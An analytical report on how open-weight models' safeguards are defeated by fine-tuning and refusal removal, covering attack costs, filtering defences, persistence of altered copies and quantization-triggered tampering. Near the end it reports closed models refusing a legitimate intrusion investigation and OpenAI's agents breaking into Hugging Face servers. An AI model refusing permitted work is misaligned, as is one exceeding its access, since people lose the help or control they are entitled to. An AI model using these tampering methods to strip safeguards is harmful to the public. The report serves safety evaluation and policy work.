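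The study is also a limited test of adding missing knowledge, because gpt-oss may not have been missing much. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the model's training data and roughly halved the use of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced. The study might have found larger gains, at greater cost, in a model that lacked the knowledge.

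The extra training barely improved the model's cybersecurity skills. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges not used in training, the altered model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every model they tested, including o3, failed every simulated network exercise unless it received hints.

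Most of the failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. It had a web browser but didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts. Better cybersecurity data wouldn't necessarily fix these problems. Solving them would require a more capable model in general, which the assumed attacker could not build.

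Repeated attempts might have partly compensated. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They consider this feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, for example when searching public code for weaknesses, but think it would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's High threshold in either field, even with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack". Few attackers would have such good tools, so the study may overstate what outsiders could do. However, OpenAI was testing a model it hoped to release, which put it in much the same position as researchers testing a defence they designed. SecureBio tested the altered model but did not make the alterations.

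Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have underestimated the model's full ability because their training data were fairly small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and further training on text might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning did not. The study gives a serious estimate of what a strong attacker could achieve with gpt-oss in 2025, but a determined outside team could still have achieved more.

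### Later open models need less work

OpenAI's second reason for releasing gpt-oss was that other open-weight models already matched it on most biology tests. OpenAI compared it with DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, all from 2025 and without malicious fine-tuning. Stronger models have since appeared, including Kimi K3, which Reflection used as its comparison in 2026. The marginal risk of gpt-oss is probably smaller now than at its release, but only because attackers have better models to start from.

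A better starting model can make a difficult job easy. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a seven-figure budget and still could not bring gpt-oss to High capability in biology. But if an open model already has that capability and refuses to use it, an attacker needs only the skill to remove the refusal. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology in July 2025, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that lag also held for biology, open models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates concern general ability and ChatGPT Agent came with its own tools.

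Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that a series of releases could get there without any single one appearing to add much risk. To notice this, developers would need to repeat the worst-case test for each important model. As of their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

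### What the EU asks of evaluators

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, addresses how strong a mock attacker should be in tests of the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk they are studying. Elicitation means technical work to bring out what a model can do, and the code lists fine-tuning as one example. If a plausible attacker could fine-tune a model to make it more dangerous, its evaluators should therefore be able to do the same.

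Besides matching the attacker, signatories must also use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, so a company can't justify a weak test by assuming that only novices will misuse its model. A separate provision asks signatories to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example.

The code also suggests that evaluation teams should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the relevant field. For a biology risk, that would mean someone close to the person with both skills in the earlier example. Suitable qualifications include a doctorate or three years of directly relevant work. The team should have adequate computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories must normally involve independent evaluators too, which should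 reduce the problem of developers attacking their own work.

According to the European Commission, the code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Many of the small models in TamperBench would presumably fall outside that chapter.

The EU code is also much more specific about thieves than about tamperers. Its definition of non-state attackers from outside a company nearly repeats RAND's description of a criminal syndicate at OC3, including the headcount and the budget, which it gives in euros. For misuse actors, the code gives no headcount, budget or level of machine-learning skill, and leaves each company to work these out from its own risk scenarios. One company could therefore test its model with a single afternoon of fine-tuning while another repeated OpenAI's study,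 and each could match the attacker it had chosen.

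## Compute, data and money

A developer who wants to test a safeguard against an attacker with $10,000 has to work out how much tampering that money would buy. Researchers who attack safeguards usually state their budgets in training steps, examples, tokens, or hours on a GPU (the type of processor that does most AI training) rather than in dollars, and each of these units leaves out something that affects the cost.

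### What a step leaves out

In one training step, a model processes a batch of examples and then adjusts its weights once. The amount of text it processes in a whole run is therefore

tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares its own fine-tuning attacks with those in ten earlier papers. All the papers tried to extract biology knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses from models with at least a billion weights. The longest run in each earlier paper ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. The table includes Che and colleagues' study and two others from the list, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The table's last column is the product of the two before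 it.

| Study | Different examples | Examples per step | Steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Łucki and colleagues ran three times as many steps as Qi and colleagues, but their model processed less than a twentieth as many examples. These example counts are upper limits, because each multiplies a paper's largest batch by its longest run, and the two may come from different experiments. The figures also reflect how long the researchers ran their attacks, which can be much longer than the safeguards lasted.

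### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model that had never learnt hazardous biology would resist tampering better than one trained to suppress it. There was reason to expect it would, because Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous topics. The strong filter dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored some. Filtering added less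 than 1% to the computation.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge about biological weapons. When the models rated each possible answer separately, the strong filter reduced the score from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the score fell from 43% to 35%. Average scores on general tests barely changed.

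The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the filtered topics. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

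A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies with a question, and none of the defences withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that filtering works better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. A developer who wants a model to refuse such requests therefore still needs other safeguards.

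The experiment was narrow, using small models that had no training for conversation and were weaker than others of their size. The attack used a lot of text but only four fine-tuning runs, whereas TamperBench gave each attack 40 trials on each model. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks as well as they could but acknowledge that other kinds of tampering would probably recover more. They don't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle, because anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands.

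### Later tests of filtering

Most later studies have tested the method on other models. *Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, did fine-tune the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model on 130 million tokens. It did so to find out which tokens the model learned most from, and didn't test how long the safeguard would last.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, filtered biology out of the training data of a 254-million-parameter model. Restoring its performance on biology to the level of an unfiltered model took 85 to 92 million tokens of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medicine out of the training data of a model about four times as large, and undoing the filtering took only 100,000 tokens.

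The second filter was not necessarily hundreds of times worse, because the two attacks had different standards to meet. The unfiltered model in Shilov and colleagues' study had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, so it set a high standard for the altered model to match. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learnt medicine from educational web pages, while the test used medical research articles. Their attack also trained on such articles, which probably made the standard easier to reach. A token count therefore means little unless the reader knows the point at which the researchers considered the safeguard undone.

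Ratios within a single study are more useful. Shilov and colleagues needed about seven times as many tokens to undo filtering as to undo unlearning applied after training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found advantages of 1.5 to 13 times in their largest models, depending on how they filtered. They also report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that an unfiltered model could have reached the same poor level of medical knowledge with about one seven-thousandth of the pretraining computation. This figure does not measure the resources needed for tampering.

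Glarou and Jaggi also added a second defence to filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to become worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. Undoing both defences took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone.

Filtering has worked less well in specialised biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. They could restore the lost performance of the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, for $47 to $79 of computing time. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already warned that fine-tuning might reverse filtering in such models.

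Maiwald and colleagues also put the cost of reversing the filtering in Deep Ignorance at less than $100. They say that training on 305 million tokens restores the lost knowledge, whereas Deep Ignorance says its models resisted that amount. If Maiwald and colleagues are right, $100 would be enough to undo the safeguard, but by Deep Ignorance's account the safeguard would largely survive an attack on that budget.

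### From tokens to dollars

A common rule estimates the computation in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To process a token, a model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much again, which makes six operations in total. The real figure can be higher. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 in their pretraining runs, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

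A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, P in the rule is the number of active parameters.

The table applies the rule to a model the size of Deep Ignorance and to a large mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters. The figures are illustrative calculations, not published measurements. They assume 300 million tokens per run and a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. That speed is realistic for Nvidia's H100, since O'Brien and colleagues sustained 558 trillion in pretraining and Maiwald and colleagues assumed about 336 trillion. The figures also assume a price of $4 per H100-hour, which Maiwald and colleagues used in October 2026.

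| | 6.9 billion parameters | 49 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one run | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPU-hours for one run | 9 | 61 |
| Cost of one run | $35 | $245 |
| GPU-hours for 40 runs | 345 | 2,450 |
| Cost of 40 runs | $1,380 | $9,800 |

RAND allows an OC1 amateur $1,000, which would cover one run on either model, or about 29 runs on the smaller one. Forty runs on either model would fit within OC2's $10,000, though the larger model would use nearly all of it. At the lower speed that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, 40 runs on the larger model would cost about $11,700, which falls in OC3. A modest change in efficiency can therefore change the tier even if the attacker and the safeguard stay the same.

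The actual attacks on Deep Ignorance support the estimate for the smaller model. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a related Nvidia chip. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for all four runs, or roughly $50 per run at $5 per chip per hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170, still well within OC1.

Despite the 20-fold improvement in Glarou and Jaggi's study, the attack still takes very little compute. By the same rule, training their billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens would take an ideal GPU about half a minute. Their method might add a more meaningful amount of compute to attacks on larger models, since its advantage over filtering alone increased with each model size they tried.

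### What the sum leaves out

Memory is a bigger problem than computation for a very large model. If the mixture-of-experts model has 1.05 trillion parameters, all of them must be available even though only 49 billion process each token. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, they take up about 2.1 terabytes. Holding them would take 27 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would leave almost no room for anything else.

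Training also needs memory for intermediate results and for the information used to adjust the weights. Methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones need less of this memory, but they still have to load the full model.

At the same price, a cluster of 27 GPUs costs $108 an hour, whether or not it is doing useful work. If an engineer spends an eight-hour day getting the software to run, the cluster costs $864 that day, more than three times the ideal cost of the run. Processors also lose time exchanging data, and a mixture-of-experts model can be hard to divide evenly among them. If efficiency fell to a tenth of the assumed rate, 40 runs would cost $98,000.

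Hiring an engineer for two weeks at $100 an hour would add $8,000, several times the computing bill for 40 runs on the small model. An attacker who already has the skill wouldn't need to hire one, so the same attack might cost one person $1,380 and another more than $9,000. A RAND budget alone is therefore not enough to determine how much tampering an attacker could do.

### Renting the engineering

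A hosted fine-tuning service does much of this work. The customer supplies examples, and the company provides the hardware and engineering needed to train a large open model. The customer doesn't have to rent a whole cluster or know how to spread a trillion parameters across it. An attacker who lacked the skill to modify a model could pay for the service instead.

A service can also watch for misuse, which nobody can do when an attacker works on their own machine. It receives the training data, so it could reject suspicious examples, and it could also verify the customer's identity and keep records. These measures might discourage an attacker who fears being traced. But a valid payment card reveals very little about what a customer plans to do, and if customers can download the altered weights, the service can't control how they use them.

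Hossain and colleagues describe similar checks on closed models, whose developers may let customers fine-tune them through an online service but screen the training data. They also cite research in which harmful training data got past such screening. If a service refuses to fine-tune an open-weight model, the customer can try another service or rent ordinary GPUs. Identity checks therefore hinder an attacker who needs the company's engineering much more than one who could do the work alone.

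### When data cost more than computing

O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be a greater obstacle than computation. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and significant expert help to collect suitable data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, according to their creators. On those figures, an attack whose computing costs fit within OC1 would need an OC3 budget once data is included.

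The $200,000 is only a rough guide to what an attacker would pay. It includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker may not need. The biology papers in the collection came from PubMed, a public database, so much of the value lay in experts' choice of papers. But truly hazardous information could be much harder to find or verify than this stand-in material.

The quality of an attacker's data matters as well as the quantity. In *Bergson*, leaving out the tenth of the tokens that had most influenced the model's biology performance did about 21 times as much damage as leaving out a random tenth. Two attackers with the same number of tokens could therefore get very different results.

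Data are also easy to copy. The first attacker may spend months assembling a dataset that the next can get without that work, unless the dataset's owner restricts access. For WMDP, users must register before downloading its papers on hazardous topics.

The barrier was much lower in Maiwald and colleagues' study because most of the relevant protein sequences were already public, and the study excluded the cost of finding and preparing them. But their models needed data from a particular viral family to predict its proteins well. This suggests that controls on the most dangerous data could still help where those data aren't already public.

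### What money separates

Differences in budget hardly matter for distinguishing the tiers when the attacker's goal is to remove refusals. By the same ideal arithmetic, fine-tuning the large mixture-of-experts model on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each costs about 80 cents per run, or about $33 for 40 runs. Memory requirements and poor efficiency could multiply that many times, and an amateur could still afford it. Having $1 million rather than $1,000 therefore matters much less than whether the attacker, or someone whose tools they use, knows how to train a model.

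Money matters more when the attacker wants to add an ability. With 30 billion tokens instead of 300 million, a run on the large model costs $24,500, and 40 runs cost $980,000, just below the OC3 ceiling. A careful attacker would do most of the trials on a smaller scale, so the total could be much lower. Reinforcement learning would raise the cost, because the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from. As OpenAI's study of gpt-oss showed, even a large budget doesn't guarantee success. The attacker may still lack data, skill or a capable enough starting model.

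A safeguard can make tampering only so expensive, because an attacker with suitable data and expertise could instead train an equivalent model from scratch without the safeguard. Pretraining each Deep Ignorance model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or roughly $63,000 at $4 an hour. Even a perfect safeguard on a model that size couldn't push the computing cost of getting an unprotected equivalent beyond an OC3 budget. The largest models can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the limit for them is high enough that safeguards could, in principle, separate the tiers.

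A fine-tuning budget also covers only one way to attack a model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences built to resist fine-tuning could fail against cheaper kinds of tampering, so a safeguard that withstands a $10,000 training run may still fail against an attacker who has the same budget but uses another method.

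## Persistence of the attacker and of the altered model

Security specialists use "persistence" to mean an attacker's willingness to continue after a failure, which they tend to associate with professionals. An attacker whose $10,000 attempt fails, for example, can try another method, or the same method for longer. Specialists also use the word for staying inside a computer system, and in weight tampering it can mean how long an altered model lasts. Each meaning has to be considered separately for an open-weight model.

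The first meaning of persistence comes from "advanced persistent threat", a common term for the most capable hacking groups. NIST's glossary defines this as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period. The adversary adapts to the defender's resistance and is determined to maintain the level of interaction it needs to achieve its objectives.

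The second comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods published by the US non-profit MITRE. There, persistence means keeping access to a system "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". For example, an intruder who has created a spare account can return after the company changes the password they stole.

The third meaning of "persistence" has no standard definition. It covers both how long altered weights stay altered and how long they remain available. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, uses the word in the second sense, for altered models that remain available after someone removes the original.

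### Patience without risk

In a guarded network, a long campaign is evidence of skill because every attempt risks discovery. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and each failure has a chance d of alerting the defender, who then ends the operation. If the attempts are independent and the attacker never gives up, the chance of eventual success is

P(success) = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If two intruders each succeed in 1% of attempts, a clumsy one who alerts the defender in 5% of failures has a 17% chance of getting in before alerting the defender. A careful one who does so in 0.1% of failures has a 91% chance. On a downloaded model, failures never alert the defender, so both intruders would eventually succeed and the careful one's stealth gives no advantage.

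These attackers would need 100 attempts on average, which would cost $3,500 at the $35 per run estimated earlier for a small model. One person with a modest income could afford this, so the months and years of effort in RAND's higher levels are a poor guide to who could keep trying.

The rest of NIST's definition also fits poorly, because the developer's defence of a particular set of open weights ends at release, leaving the attacker no new countermeasures to adapt to. The developer of a closed model can keep strengthening its defences. CBS News reports that after people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had found to improve its safeguards. An attack on a closed model may therefore help the company improve it, while the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of the attempt.

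The simplest way for an attacker to persist is to train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six published defences to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three learning rates (how strongly each training step changes the weights). Each of the 72 runs lasted 3,375 steps and went through the same 9,000 harmful examples three times. Every model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

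One defence, VAA, held up better. It kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model already scored much lower than undefended Zephyr on general tests (0.425 against 0.664). On Qwen3-8B, VAA failed at the highest learning rate, but the model's general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker got a less useful model.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and used a single set of harmful examples. VAA might also have failed on Zephyr after more than three passes. Still, the study is good evidence that a defence that holds for a few hundred steps may not hold for a few thousand, even if the attacker tries nothing new.

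### No foothold to keep

Persistence in MITRE's sense hardly applies to an open-weight model, because the attacker has the file on a machine they control and nobody can lock them out by changing a password.

An attacker who rents computers depends on an account that the provider could close, but they would need it only until they had downloaded the altered weights, and they could open another elsewhere. Someone who later uses the altered model to break into a hospital's network may need to maintain access to that network, but the person who altered the model does not need that skill.

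An altered model can also be an attacker's foothold in a victim's system. The *Persistence* entry in ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes leaving manipulated models or poisoned training data there. This attacker wants a company to run the altered model without noticing the change, whereas someone who tampers with a model to get help with a weapon intends to run it themselves.

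### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can't update or recall the copies of an open-weight model that people already have, including altered copies. Anyone who saved a copy can run it for as long as they have suitable hardware and software.

Altered models are less certain to stay publicly available than to survive in private copies, because a website can take them down. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, or about 2.4 for each original. One account had published 936 of the compressed copies, but the account and its models have since disappeared from the site. 10a Labs reports that copies still circulate but does not give a number.

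These figures are approximate because 10a Labs counted pages on the site, some of which may hold duplicate weights, and had a language model classify them without human checks. Removing a page could still hinder a newcomer who doesn't know where else to look, but it doesn't affect copies that other people have saved.

### What survives later changes

People often modify a published model before using it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models account for 21% of Hugging Face downloads, and models modified two or more times for 7%. These later changes could weaken a safeguard that is still in place or restore one that a tamperer removed. Researchers have studied the weakening of safeguards much more than their restoration.

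Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every quantization method it tested weakened safety, and that lower precision did more damage. However, the literature review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the results inconclusive for methods applied after training, and cites a study in which moderate quantization made jailbreaks harder. The review finds more consistent damage from methods that build quantization into training, while *Q-resafe* reports larger safety losses from methods applied afterwards.

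*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that compression may even strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. According to work cited in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), pruning, which removes weights, often harms safety training more than quantization does. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested at full precision will behave the same way in a compressed copy. Yet Hossain and colleagues observe that evaluators often test only the original model.

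Unlearning seems especially vulnerable to quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that quantizing models could restore up to 83% of the information they had supposedly unlearned. Rounding is a plausible explanation. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the effect of the unlearning disappears.

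In principle, rounding could erase a tamperer's small changes in the same way and bring the refusals back, but there is no direct evidence on whether it does. 10a Labs counted compressed copies of altered models but did not test whether they still answered harmful requests. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and 43% of these applications mention Ollama, which distributes compressed models. The applications' programmers presumably found that the models worked, but this is only indirect evidence.

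A change can also appear only after compression. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) mentions an attack that leaves a model harmless at full precision but makes it harmful once it is quantized. An evaluator who examined only the published file would miss this tampering.

Merging combines the weights of several models without further training, for example by averaging them. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a single unsafe model could dominate the merged one, making it easier to jailbreak while hardly affecting its scores on ordinary tasks. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), refusal dominated instead, carrying over in every merge tested and largely destroying the other model's skill at a classification task. The researchers traced this to refusal training, which had changed each layer of the model four to five times as much as classification training. If the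 larger change usually prevails, a merge could preserve tampering or undo it, but one study of deliberately blanket refusals can't establish that it does.

Merging seems to affect willingness more than knowledge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two chat models with its version from before final training. The merged models scored lower on avoiding toxic text, but their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat, at 60–62% for the Qwen model.

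In the Deep Ignorance experiments, harmless fine-tuning undid the added safeguards but not the filtering. There is no good evidence on whether such fine-tuning can bring back refusals that someone deliberately removed. People who want the refusals back have ways to restore them, but a tamperer has no reason to use them. *Q-realign* (2026), for instance, uses the compression step to recover safety that a model lost in fine-tuning.

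Even if compression reversed some tampering, the tamperer could go back to a saved copy and compress it differently. The developer cannot fix a safeguard that fails in copies other people already have.

### Why a grade needs a date

Suppose an evaluator finds that removing a safeguard takes an OC3 budget. As the attack scores discussed earlier showed, publishing a tool could make that result out of date overnight. More generally, the weights stay the same while attackers' methods and hardware improve, so the lowest tier able to defeat the safeguard can fall but not rise.

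In symbols, let M(t) be the set of attacks known at time t, and c(m, t) the cost of using attack m on those weights. The cost of the cheapest attack is

C(t) = the smallest c(m, t) for any m in M(t).

If nobody forgets an attack and no attack becomes more expensive, C can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise.

Fixed weights are the safest assumption, as long as the grade refers to a particular file. Developers sometimes publish a new version under nearly the same name, and the old grade does not cover that version.

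The premise that attackers keep what they have learned is also mostly sound. According to 10a Labs, removing a model's refusals required working knowledge of its internals until November 2025, when a public tool reduced the work to a single command. If a website removed the tool, people who had saved it could still use it, and others would know that such a tool was possible.

Costs are less predictable, because the price of renting processors can rise with demand, a fine-tuning service can start screening its customers, and the owner of a useful dataset can restrict access to it. The phrase "can only fall" therefore describes the effect of accumulating knowledge well, but it is too strong for the price an attacker pays in a given month.

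Falling hardware prices alone would probably lower a grade slowly. Suppose an attack costs $40,000 and the cost halves every two years, a rate invented for this example. The cost would fall to OC2's limit of $10,000 after four years and to OC1's limit of $1,000 after nearly eleven. A new method could cut the cost as much in a week, so the research literature is a better guide than processor prices to when a safeguard needs retesting.

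A grade may also be wrong from the start, since tests like those of O'Brien and colleagues may miss a stronger attack. When a later team breaks the safeguard with few resources, the recorded grade falls, even if that attack was always possible. A grade could also occasionally rise, if the first evaluators counted an attack as successful without noticing that it ruined the model.

### Whether old models still matter

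One objection is that by the time an amateur can defeat an old model's safeguard, better open-weight models will be available, and the attacker will use one of those instead.

Current evidence suggests that open models are replaced quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index; its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. The best closed model was still well ahead, with 60 points against 51.

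An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap in private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on one visual reasoning test. Even with a gap of seven or eight months, a leading open model could lose its lead within about a year if open models keep pace with closed ones. None of these figures measures biology or the ability to cause harm.

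The reply works best for an attacker who needs the most capable model available. It is also stronger in cybersecurity, where vendors fix old weaknesses, so an ageing model may know mostly about flaws that no longer exist. But a known pathogen remains dangerous after newer models appear, so a model that could give useful help with it in 2026 could probably still do so in 2030.

Older models may also be easier to run. Of the altered-model pages that 10a Labs found, 41% were for models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which fit on many laptops. 10a Labs also found GitHub pages for two hacking tools built on an altered version of Mixtral, a 2023 model, but the pages don't show how many people still use the tools.

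The reply also depends on newer models being no harder to tamper with. Suppose an amateur can remove the refusals from an old model that is good enough for some harmful task, but the developers of newer models have filtered the relevant knowledge out of the training data. The amateur would then do better with the old model until someone found a cheap way to put the knowledge back into the newer ones.

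## Why the tiers blur for open-weight models

An attacker's tier is a good guide to what they can do with an open-weight model only if they have to do all the work themselves, and often they don't. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper describes three ways to misuse such a model. Someone could use it as released, since open models are often less safe than closed ones. They could change the weights themselves, which he says would cost a few thousand dollars at most. Or they could download a copy that somebody else has already altered. Only the second requires the attacker to know how to modify weights.

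The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, co-written by Casper and published in October 2026, ends with nine predictions about such an attack. It defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the interview, Casper predicts, without specifying the attacker's tier, that the attack will probably involve a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

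People can act above their own tier by reusing someone else's work, getting an AI model to supply the skills they lack, or joining others who have those skills.

### One modifier, many users

If copying an altered model or a tampering tool costs almost nothing, and using either takes much less skill than making it, then one capable person can give everyone else the result by publishing their work.

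In 2026, the Financial Times used such a tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report (reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The report doesn't describe the technical background of whoever ran the tool, so it is stronger evidence that the job takes little time than that it takes little skill. Google told the newspaper that this kind of tampering is a known challenge for all open models, which is fairly persuasive because Google publishes such models itself.

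Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (an NPR report on WXXI News) that the work used to need a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Alice tests models for AI developers, so it benefits from concern about model safety. But counts by 10a Labs support the general trend. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before the tool came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the following four and a half months. The number of people or groups publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

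Estimates of how many altered models exist vary widely, partly because researchers define them differently. The highest estimate comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit whose research appears in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Possible interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's author | Models altered with his tool | More than 3,500, with 13 million downloads | Promotes the tool |
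| NPR | "Abliterated" models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 in 2026, about 600 in 2024 | None obvious |
| 10a Labs | Hugging Face pages connected with removing safeguards, including copies | 12,360 by early March 2026 | Works in AI security |
| Casper | Altered models that a keyword search finds on Hugging Face | 15,000 in October 2026 | Argues for stronger safeguards |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Hugging Face pages advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | More than 29,000 in late September 2026 | Wants such models off public sites |

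The tool author's figures need the most caution. By 10a Labs' numbers, his tool had produced roughly 800 altered models by early March, a little over half of the newly altered models after its release. He gave his figure of more than 3,500 later in 2026, so rapid growth could explain part of the difference. He may also have included repackaged copies. One person or program can download many files, so the 13 million downloads don't mean 13 million users.

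None of this requires the typical attacker to have become more skilled. What matters is whether anyone who can defeat the safeguard is willing to share the result. If n people can do it, and each independently has a chance s of publishing, then

P(at least one publishes) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Suppose that 200 people could defeat a new safeguard and each has a 2% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one does is about 98%. With only five such people, it is just under 10%. A stronger safeguard can therefore protect a model from amateurs indirectly, by reducing the number of experts who might do the work for them. The experts' motives also matter, because a government laboratory would probably keep its method secret, while a hobbyist who thinks developers shouldn't restrict their models has a reason to publish.

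Many people publish versions of open-weight models with ordinary refusals removed. Tech Against Terrorism reports that altered versions of popular models appear less than three days after release. It compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with an altered copy on its own safety test, and the original scored 97 out of 100 while the copy scored about 3.

The number of altered models doesn't show how many attackers there are. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". When OpenAI's agents broke into his company's servers, advanced closed models refused to help with the investigation because they misclassified it as an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models it tested. NPR found mainly anecdotes,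 including one in which a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives.

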